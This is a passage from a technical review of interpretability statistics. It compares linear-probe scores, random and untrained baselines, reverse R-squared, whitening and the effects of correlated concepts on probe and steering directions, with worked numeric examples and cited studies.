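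Better statistics cannot always narrow the choice of explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is on. Either unit alone explains the output perfectly. More data of the same kind would never distinguish these two explanations, but switching individual units on and off shows that both contribute.

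According to the paper, most improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limits on probe size and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This counters the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. These remedies can also take little computation, since 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

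### Shuffling the concepts

Another comparison keeps the trained network but breaks the link between its activations and the concepts. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, labelled 2,458 sentences with the concepts they mentioned, such as a location, a theatre name and a film genre. They fitted one vector per concept so that the sum of a sentence's concept vectors approximated its embedding, the single vector a model gives the whole sentence. They then predicted the average embedding of a combination of concepts left out of the fit, and repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled among the embeddings.

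For SBERT, a model trained to compare sentences, the average cosine between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.776 with the true labels and 0.487 with shuffled ones. For Llama, the values were 0.936 and 0.815. SBERT therefore gained more over its shuffled baseline (0.289, compared with 0.121 for Llama), even though Llama's score was higher.

The same test on BERT at different stages of training gives the clearest warning about raw cosines.

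| Training steps | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Right combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9545 | 0.9149 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 48% |

The untrained network has the highest cosine of all because its sentence embeddings point in almost the same direction, and so does any prediction made from them. Shuffling the labels shows this. Guo and colleagues conclude that the additive structure emerges during training.

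The last column complicates that conclusion. The untrained network scored 44%, the same as after a million training steps, while five random guesses among the 90 combinations of concepts would include the right one about 6% of the time. Sentences about the same concepts tend to share words, and a random network probably preserves enough of that overlap for a linear model to use. Most of the success on this measure therefore does not depend on training, and shuffled labels alone would not reveal that.

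### Recovering the variables behind the data

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that a few hidden variables, such as an object's size and position, generate each input. They prove that a classifier trained to the lowest possible loss can recover these variables up to a linear map. The result holds if the hidden variables of each class cluster around a point on a sphere, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly a bell curve wrapped around the sphere). The classes must also be numerous and well spread out, and different values of these variables must always produce different inputs.

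Lee and colleagues also tested whether linear decoders could predict human annotations of photographs, such as object size and position, from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers. The decoders did significantly better than chance. This test is weaker than the theorem, which gives a reason why training could produce linear structure. An object's position is visible in the pixels, so an untrained network might also beat chance. A later section covers measurements that compare trained and untrained networks. Lee and colleagues add that assumptions such as the von Mises–Fisher distribution are hard to justify for real data.

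### Copies with the same mean and covariance

Another null comparison comes from neuroscience. In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham asked whether patterns found in recordings of many neurons were just by-products of simpler features of the data. They generated artificial recordings that matched the means and covariances of the real ones but were otherwise as random as possible. If a pattern appears equally often in the artificial data, the means and covariances are enough to explain it.

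Ahnouch and Elaachak used this approach in their study of whitened image and caption vectors. Earlier researchers had concluded that the whitened coordinates followed a normal distribution, because about 98% of them passed a normality test on groups of 250 images. When Ahnouch and Elaachak tested 5,000 images at once, only 26.4% passed, compared with 96.4% for normally distributed data. The lengths of the whitened image vectors also varied about six times as much as in artificial copies with the same mean and covariance. The vectors from all six image models they tested differed from their copies in this way.

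Whether such copies can test a linear probe depends on what they match. If they match only the activations, their link to the labels is gone, and the comparison resembles shuffling. If they also match the covariance c between each coordinate and the label y, the best linear regression on them has exactly the same R-squared as on the real data, because

R² = cᵀΣ⁻¹c / variance(y),

which contains nothing but variances and covariances. Copies of this kind can therefore never cast doubt on a regression probe. They are useful for claims about structure beyond the covariance, such as clusters, circles or unusual lengths.

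### Measuring separability without a probe

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) measures separability without training a probe. It projects the activations onto random subspaces and estimates N*, the smallest number of dimensions in which the two classes are still typically separable. Capacity is 2/N*, so it is high when a few random dimensions are enough. For 256 nearly orthogonal activations with random labels, N* would be about 128, in line with Cover's halfway point.

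In a reasoning model that worked through nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time, the capacity for each intermediate result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, fell afterwards, and rose again when a later step needed it. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the step was over, so it showed that the result was still available but not that it had become much harder to separate.

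This measure has no penalty to tune or train-test split. But unlike the best possible probe accuracy, it depends on the inner product, because stretching one axis changes which random subspaces separate the classes.

### Rejecting a null does not establish linearity

Lee and colleagues object to all tests of this kind. To choose a null, researchers have to assume what activations would look like without linear representations, and nobody knows that. If the data differ from the null, the test rules out only that alternative. Rejecting a normal distribution, for example, is weak evidence about whether concepts have directions.

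Suppose an activation has one coordinate that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the concept is its square, with values 0, 1, 4 and 9. The best straight line reaches an R-squared of 0.92. With enough examples, shuffled labels would almost never come close, so a permutation test would reject its null hypothesis. Yet the relation is exactly quadratic, and a probe that could square its input would reach an R-squared of 1.

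The p-value doesn't measure how linear a relation is, either. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) used linear regression to predict ratings of the state of mind a text expresses. R-squared was 0.791 for one embedding model and 0.632 for another, but both results had a p-value of 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles.

The objection is strongest when researchers report only whether a test rejected the null. They give evidence about linearity itself if they also report the size of the gain over an untrained network and how much better a nonlinear probe does than a linear one. In the quadratic example, the nonlinear probe gains 0.08, and whether that is small enough to call the relation linear depends on the tolerance chosen beforehand.

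## Why does one score report a linear code where another reports little?

Suppose a network's activations have 100 coordinates that vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the first coordinate equals the concept. A linear probe can read the concept perfectly, so forward R-squared is 1. If we instead predict the activations from the concept, we get the first coordinate right but can only guess the mean for the other 99, so reverse R-squared is 1 − 99/100 = 0.01. The scores differ because forward R-squared measures how well we can read the concept from the activations, while reverse R-squared measures how much of the activations' variance the concept accounts for.

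The reverse score also depends on the inner product, while the best possible forward score does not. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, its variance becomes 100 and the reverse score rises to 100/199, or about 0.50. Multiplying that coordinate by 100 instead gives a score of 0.99. Whenever the forward score is exactly 1 and some variance is unexplained, we can choose coordinates that give any reverse score between 0 and 1. A reverse score therefore describes a network in the coordinates that training produced.

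For a single concept, the reverse score cannot exceed the best forward score. The reverse score averages the squared correlation between the concept and each coordinate, weighted by the coordinate's variance, while the forward score comes from a probe that can use the best combination of coordinates. With several concepts, the reverse score can exceed the average forward score. If the activations are an exact linear function of only one of five independent concepts, the reverse score is 1 but the average forward score is 0.2.

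### Predicting the model from the brain

The name "reverse predictivity" comes from neuroscience, where researchers often judge image models by how well their activations predict the responses of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar (2025) also predicted in the reverse direction, from neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, to individual model units. Models that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between one monkey's neurons and another's worked about equally well in both directions.

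In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar concludes that today's models solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use. This conclusion calls for some caution because the number of features in a model also affects the score, as the 100-coordinate example suggests. A unit that cannot be predicted from the neurons may also do the same job as they do, in a different form.

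### A strict definition of a "linear world model"

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, replaced the neurons with known properties of an image, such as the position of each object. They call these properties factors. A network is a "linear world model" of the factors if its activation f(x) for an image x has the form

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x),

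where z(x) contains the whitened factors, μ is a constant and ε(x) is a remainder uncorrelated with the factors. The variance of the remainder must be at most σ² times the variance that the factors carry. When it is exactly σ² times as large, the reverse score is 1/(1 + σ²). In the 100-coordinate example, σ² is 99. The definition sets no cut-off for σ², so it works better as a scale than as a yes-or-no test.

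Their formula for the reverse score is

reverse R² = 1 − (average squared error in predicting f from the factors) / (total variance of f).

A low value could mean that the factors are minor or that the variance is spread over too many directions for any few factors to cover. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore derived a ceiling. With r linearly independent factors, a linear prediction can vary in at most r directions. It cannot capture more variance than the r directions in which the activations vary most, known as the leading principal directions. If λ₁ is the variance along the first of these, λ₂ along the second and so on, the ceiling is

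C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (sum of all the λs).

The film reviews from the first section, where length has a variance of 100 and sentiment a variance of 1, show why this helps.

| Made-up network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal coordinates, one of them the concept | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Film reviews, concept is sentiment | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
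| Film reviews after whitening | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

With 100 equal coordinates, no single concept could explain more than 0.01 of the variance. In the reviews, length accounts for nearly all the variance that one concept could explain.

Another score, spectral concentration, measures whether the leading directions follow the factors, regardless of how much variance those directions carry. It is the reverse score computed after keeping only the r leading directions and whitening them. For sentiment in the film reviews it is 0, because the leading direction follows length.

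Either measure can give a low score even when the activation depends only on the concept. Suppose a concept z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the activation is (z, 3z²). The first coordinate has a variance of 2/3, the second has a variance of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The reverse score is therefore 0.25, and the remaining 75% of the variance comes from the second coordinate, which depends on z nonlinearly.

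### The same forward score from three networks

Kutluozen and colleagues tested these measures on small networks with known factors. They drew a random point from a square, mapped its two coordinates to 256 values with fixed random cosine functions, and passed those values through a two-layer ReLU network. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained others to output the two coordinates through a linear readout. The table gives the results for networks 1,024 units wide.

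| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | about 1 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |

The random networks already had a forward score near 1 at a width of about 100, as the random-features argument of the previous section predicts. Their reverse score levelled off near 0.2. Their activations depend only on the two numbers, so the other 80% is curvature, as in the example (z, 3z²). When the researchers plotted the readings for the two numbers against the largest remaining direction, the points lay on a flat plane for a trained network and on a saddle for a random one.

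Theory had suggested that the random networks' reverse score would fall towards zero as they grew wider, but it levelled off. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this plateau to how finite ReLU networks depart from the theory's assumptions. The input may explain it more simply. The two numbers linearly account for 24.5% of the variance in the input's 256 cosine values, so a random network that roughly preserves its input would score about that high.

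Weight decay may have raised the score from 0.78 to 0.99 by penalizing large readout weights. Reading a number from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so training with the penalty favours activations in which the two numbers account for most of the variance. This explanation is plausible, but the penalty applied to every weight in the network, so the experiment does not isolate its effect on the readout.

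Spectral concentration could not separate the two trained networks, and it separated random from trained networks less well as width grew. Its value for random networks rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024.

### Twelve positions in a cartoon scene

To test large image models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles. Every scene contains four people and two animals. The same settings produce a dolphin and a turtle in one style and two horses in the other. The factors were the 12 numbers that give the positions of the six figures. The main model was the medium-sized version of DINOv3, which learns from unlabeled images and represents each one with 768 numbers.

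| Score | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty on probe weights | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, ocean style only | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Changing only the penalty doubled the untrained network's forward score. Its activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones, so a probe needed larger weights to read them, and the fixed penalty limited those weights. This is a practical example of the earlier point that rescaling activations changes what a penalised probe can achieve.

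Kutluozen and colleagues emphasise that training raised the reverse score about tenfold but the forward score only 1.4-fold once they had tuned the penalty. The reverse ratio is larger because that score starts so close to zero. In absolute terms, the forward score rose more (0.25, against 0.16 for the reverse score). Either way, the positions account for more of the variance in the trained model than in the untrained copy, but still only about a third of what 12 factors could account for.

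The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the forward score rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A larger model may represent more things besides these 12 positions.

The untrained copy is also a weak baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues ran the same analysis on the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The pixels had a forward score of 0.995 and a reverse score of 0.17, and reached 42% of their ceiling. The corresponding figures for DINOv3, averaged over both styles, were 0.91, 0.19 and 31%. An untrained network evidently scrambles much of the linear structure in the pixels. The gap between the trained and untrained networks therefore shows that training preserved or restored this structure, but not that it added any beyond what the image contained.

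### Probes that cross from one style to the other

The third property that Kutluozen and colleagues measured is whether a probe works in a different visual style, where pixels would probably do worse. They trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, after subtracting each style's mean activation. The probes used the average of DINOv3's patch vectors for each image. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained model's lead therefore hardly changed (0.41 within a style, 0.42 across). It was largest for the animals, where the untrained copy's correlation across styles was zero or negative.

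Correlation ignores errors of scale, which were severe here. In a separate test on DINOv3's summary vector for the whole image, R-squared across styles was as low as −58.8, meaning the predictions were far worse than guessing the average. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's images, R-squared was 0.16 one way and 0.31 the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained copies. The directions therefore carry over partly between styles, but the predictions need recalibration.

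Kutluozen and colleagues regard this as their strongest sign of learned structure in DINOv3. The evidence is weaker for some other models. CLIP's correlation across styles was 0.34, barely above the 0.31 of its untrained copy. For ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the untrained copy scored higher than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27).

### When the untrained network has the higher reverse score

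Photographs of celebrities gave results similar to the cartoons. With 40 yes-or-no attributes as factors, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of their ceilings, and their untrained copies reached 7–11%. On three standard sets of images, each showing one object against a simple background, the untrained copies often reached a larger share of their ceilings than the trained models did. The table gives the results for DINOv3.

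| Images | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes (one object in a coloured room) | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 |

On dSprites, the untrained network seems much worse by one score and much better by the other. Its activations vary in only about two directions, and most of that variance is linear in the factors. One or two factors can therefore dominate the reverse score while the rest are unreadable, as in the example of five independent concepts above. In such simple images, position, size and colour also account for much of the variation in pixel values. The pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse score of 0.84, so a network that barely changes its input can score highly without learning anything.

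The result also depends on how the researcher represents the factors as numbers. Suppose a network places ten evenly spaced hues around a circle. If we describe each hue by the sine and cosine of its angle, a linear map predicts the activations perfectly, so the reverse score is 1. If we number the hues from 0 to 9 instead, the score drops to 0.32, because hues 0 and 9 are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the list.

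Kutluozen and colleagues found that such choices can reverse a conclusion. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3's reverse score was 0.56 below that of its untrained copies with sines and cosines, but 0.08 above it with numbered values. The difference also changed sign for CLIP on MPI3D, but not for the other four combinations of model and image set. They conclude that a reverse score is meaningful only for a fully specified list of factors and their encoding, and that nobody should use it to rank models by quality.

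### A score of 0.99 with one concept missing

A related score tests whether an embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each concept. The embedding of a red square, for example, would be a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. Researchers estimate each vector by averaging the centred embeddings of all pictures with that colour or shape. The score is the share of the embeddings' variance that these sums reproduce. Like reverse R-squared, it measures how well the concepts predict the embeddings, so a single dominant direction can determine it.

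*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives an extreme example in a made-up two-dimensional space, where the embeddings contain one concept and some noise but no trace of a second. The score is still 0.991, and it falls to 0.564 after whitening.

The arithmetic is simple. If the first coordinate follows colour with a variance of 100 and the second is noise with a variance of 1, the sums reproduce 100/101 of the variance, or 0.99, though shape is absent. Whitening gives both coordinates a variance of 1, which lowers the score to about a half. It ends slightly higher in practice because the estimated vectors also fit some of the noise. With k concepts, n values each and one picture per combination, they reproduce on average

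k(n − 1) / (nᵏ − 1)

of pure noise. For two concepts with ten values each, that is 18%.

Whitening corrects the inflated score but doesn't show which concept is missing. A score of about 0.5 could also come from two half-represented concepts. Forward R-squared, computed separately for each concept, would be 1 for colour and near 0 for shape.

Whitening cannot lower a score that is truly 1, because an exact sum stays exact under any linear map. It can change the score when the fit is partial, as it is in real models. Uselis and colleagues kept only the directions that their probes used, then whitened the representations within them. Across several families of image models, the score was 0.4–0.6, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores tended to classify unseen combinations of concepts more accurately, which suggests that the corrected score measures something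 useful.

Linear probes can classify well even when the score is low. In another two-dimensional example, they classify both concepts perfectly while the score is only 0.53. Classification only requires each embedding to fall on the correct side of a boundary, so the embedding can move within its region without affecting the answer.

### The noise that whitening brings up

Whitening every direction can make a reverse score almost meaningless. If the concepts are uncorrelated, the score after full whitening is

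reverse R² = (number of concepts / number of dimensions) × average forward R².

It is then the forward score scaled down by a constant. With 12 positions in 768 dimensions, it could never exceed 0.016, and for DINOv3 it was 0.009. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that even an exact linear world model with a little noise loses most of its score this way, so the drop is not evidence against linearity.

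This happens because whitening magnifies weak directions. Suppose three directions have variances of 100, 1 and 0.0001, and the last is only noise. After whitening, the noise accounts for a third of the total variance. To limit this, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) divides each direction by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ, where λ is the direction's variance and ε is a ridge term, the same fix that Zhu and colleagues used. With ε = 0.01, the first two directions still have variances close to 1 after whitening, but the third has a variance of only about 0.01.

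This correction works only if the weak direction is noise. If that direction carries the concept, the correction hides it again. Keeping only the leading directions, as spectral concentration does, has the same drawback. Projecting onto the probes' directions first, as Uselis and colleagues did, keeps a weak concept as long as a probe can detect it.

### Five per cent of the variance can decide the output

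A concept with a low reverse score can still matter to the network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on new lists.

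Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy property accounted for over half of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy property and no sign of the hard one. Yet the network used both properties in the same way, through a linear readout of that layer.

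To check this, the 2024 study shifted the networks' activations along each property's difference of means. Shifts along the hard property's direction reversed the network's answer about that property, and only extremely large ones changed its answer about the easy property. Reversing the answer about the hard property took a much smaller shift than reversing the answer about the easy one, because the hard property's two groups of activations lay closer together.

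Part of the gap comes from the order in which the networks learn the properties. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard property first, that property's share of the variance grew, though the easy property still dominated. The reverse score therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on what the finished network does.

For DINOv3, the reverse score of 0.18 is evidence against the 12 positions dominating its representation of the cartoon scenes. It doesn't count against a linear probe being able to read the positions, which the forward score of 0.88 directly supports. Neither score measures whether the model uses the positions for anything, since only Lampinen and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect.

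A linear probe can also fail on a perfectly linear representation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, a network might represent three uncorrelated concepts of equal variance along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The activation is exactly the sum of the three concept vectors, each multiplied by its concept's strength, so the reverse score is 1. But no linear probe can recover three independent strengths from two numbers, and the forward score for each concept is only 0.67. If only a few concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method that looks for the fewest active concepts may recover their strengths.

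## How do correlated concepts change the direction that a method finds?

Most of the worked examples so far used concepts that vary independently, but in real data concepts often occur together. In photographs of celebrities, for example, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men. A direction computed for one concept can then include part of another. How much it includes depends on the method, so the cosine between two concept directions in the same network can be 0 or nearly 1, depending on how they were computed.

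### One network, three cosines

Suppose a made-up network has activations

h = a·u + b·v + slight noise,

where u and v are orthogonal vectors of length 1. The label a is 1 when the first concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and b does the same for the second concept. Each concept is present in half of the examples. The labels have a correlation of 0.8, so they agree in 90% of examples and differ in 10%. By construction, the network keeps the two concepts perfectly separate.

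Take the difference of means first. When a is 1, b averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and when a is −1, b averages −0.8. The difference of means for the first concept is therefore

(u + 0.8v) − (−u − 0.8v) = 2(u + 0.8v),

and for the second it is 2(v + 0.8u). The vectors u + 0.8v and v + 0.8u have a dot product of 1.6 and a squared length of 1.64 each, so their cosine is 1.6/1.64, or 0.98. This number compares the average changes that accompany each concept in this dataset. It is higher than the label correlation because each direction leans towards the other.

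Whitening gives a different answer. Ignoring the noise, the covariance Σ in coordinates along u and v has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The two directions are its columns, Σe₁ and Σe₂, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). Their inner product after whitening is

(Σe₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Σe₂) = e₁ᵀΣe₂ = 0.8,

and both now have length 1, so the cosine is 0.80. This is exactly the label correlation, and it would be the same for any u and v that do not lie on one line. In this setting, the whitened cosine therefore measures the dataset and contains no information about the angle between u and v.

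A least-squares probe has the weights w = Σ⁻¹c, where c is the covariance between the activations and the label. For the first concept, c = Σe₁, so w = e₁, which is u. The weights for the second concept are v, so the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0. This cosine compares the directions used to read the two concepts from the activations, each of which accounts for the other concept.

The probe weights happen to match the network's vectors here, but they do not in general. The table also includes two networks in which u and v overlap.

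| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cosine between u and v | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between the labels | 0.80 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Cosine between differences of means | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The same after whitening | 0.80 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Cosine between least-squares probe weights | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

In Network B, the difference of means is right and the probe weights have the wrong sign, because the weights for the first concept must have a dot product of zero with v. Correlated labels can also hide an overlap as well as create one. In Network C, a negative correlation in the data exactly cancels the overlap in the network, so a researcher using differences of means would report two orthogonal concepts.

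### Reading a concept and writing it

Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) had made a similar distinction in brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where they call the first vector a pattern and the second a filter. They warn that a surgeon who treated a classifier's large weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

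In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The heartbeat sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the other's, although it records none of the signal, because its reading is needed to remove the heartbeat. The pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each sensor, is (1, 0) because only the first sensor records the signal.

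A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has almost none (0.04). The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best classifier uses the weights (1, 2) to cancel it, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

To turn a single filter into a pattern, one multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data. For a least-squares probe this gives

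Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹c = c,

and for a yes-or-no label, c points in the same direction as the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore the pattern that belongs to the probe.

A probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the two for 150 probes and found a median cosine of only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. The weights also depended more on the training sample than the pattern did. Among five versions of each probe, the least similar pair typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern.

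A filter shows how best to predict the label in a given dataset, and a pattern shows how activations differ on average when the label differs. Neither is "the" direction of the concept. Someone steering a model usually wants to know how the activation would change if only that concept changed, and which vector is better for this depends on the network. In Network A, adding the difference of means for the first concept to an example without either concept moves it from (−1, −1) to (1, 0.6), which nearly switches on the second concept too, so the probe's weights would be the better choice. In Network B, adding the probe's weights lowers the second concept by 0.6 for every 1 that it raises the first, while adding the difference of means changes only the first.

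*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses Haufe and colleagues' distinction to argue for the difference of means. The argument applies only if the dataset used to compute the direction is balanced, so that the unwanted concept varies independently of the intended one, as it does in Network B. The paper also reports that results on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background, improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

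### The mass-mean probe and its correction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, combined the two vectors in what they call a mass-mean probe. They took the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, θ, and used it in two ways:

p(true) = σ(θᵀh) for statements from a different dataset
p(true) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h) for new statements from the same dataset

Here σ is the function that turns a number into a probability, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the true and false groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which statements vary for reasons other than truth. This correction turns a vector for changing activations into one for reading truth from them. Marks and Tegmark proved that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the corrected direction is the one that logistic regression finds.

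In the larger models, mass-mean probes, which use the difference of means, classified statements about as well as logistic regression, but the two directions had different effects on the model. Marks and Tegmark computed both directions from statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does a true one). In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55), but logistic regression was better at making true statements look false (0.99 against 0.89).

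Correlated concepts complicate this result, because true statements also tend to be more probable text. For the Spanish statements, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the 70B model gave them. Marks and Tegmark therefore computed another direction from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the 13B model, the difference of means from this text scored 0.70, close to the truth direction's 0.77, while logistic regression on the same text scored 0.05. Some of the difference of means' advantage may therefore come from correlated features rather than from a purer truth direction.

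They also tried to break the correlation between truth and probability by adding negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", for which false text is often the more probable. The correlation was −0.63 for these statements, compared with 0.85 for the original city statements. Adding them raised the score of the difference of means from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. The same strategy failed for numbers. When they added "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y", the score in the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26. They call this result surprising and do not explain it.

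The best direction for steering may also lie between the two. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the family

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ,

which runs from the corrected direction when λ is small to the plain difference of means when λ is large. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this gain shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

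### Horse probes trained without horses

Image models show how much a probe can gain from correlated features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the probe on other images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object.

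The second probe was trained without any images of horses, but it could still detect them. Averaged over the 148 objects, probes trained without images of their target object classified 74% of new images correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% expected by chance. An accuracy of 81% is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the concept itself.

The two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report a cosine of 0.44 between probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. They conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy, because both probes used the same 50 negative images. If all the activations were orthogonal and equally long, that overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.5.

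The false positives may also resemble the object in relevant ways. Horses, like cows, have four legs and a hide, so a probe trained on cows could respond to horses without using the background. Other results suggest that probes do use the background. Synthetic images that strongly activated the car probe contained vegetation and road, and the building probe often responded to the upper corners of a photograph, possibly because it was detecting sky. When the researchers removed the component that the car probe shared with its false-positive counterpart, the vegetation and road became much less prominent.

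Little prevented these probes from using such features, because all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in the training data and the researchers did not penalize large weights.

### A necktie that comes with a moustache

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. For each attribute, they computed a direction that amounts to a difference of means. The cosines between these directions closely followed the correlations between the labels, forming one block for attributes more common in men and another for those more common in women. The directions for beard and necktie were similar, although one is part of a face and the other is clothing.

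To see what these directions contained, the researchers added the necktie direction to a photograph's encoding in an image generator and decoded the result. The person gained a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. In Network A, the difference of means for one concept also includes 0.8 parts of the other concept's direction.

Removing a concept can cause similar damage. Erogullari and colleagues stamped a date on 40% of photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained a classifier to detect blond hair. The classifier learned to rely on the stamp. They also added a white box more often to photographs with the stamp than to those without it. When they removed the date stamp's difference-of-means direction from the classifier's activations, accuracy improved slightly on stamped photographs but dropped significantly on clean ones.

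### How much correlation can a probe tolerate?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that had both. They trained probes on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely each probe's output followed the true label on test sentences.

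The probes' scores stayed steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. The probes outscored the sparse autoencoders tested, which learn features without labels, up to a correlation of about 0.9. One type of autoencoder, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, had a lower but steady score up to a correlation of 1.

A decline that starts slowly is what Network A would lead us to expect. Let ρ be the correlation between the labels, and let λ be the variance of the noise in each direction plus any penalty on large weights. The least-squares probe for the first concept then points along

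u + t·v, where t = λρ / (1 − ρ² + λ).

| Correlation ρ in training | Share t of the other concept, with λ = 0.1 | Correlation of the reading with its own label when the concepts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
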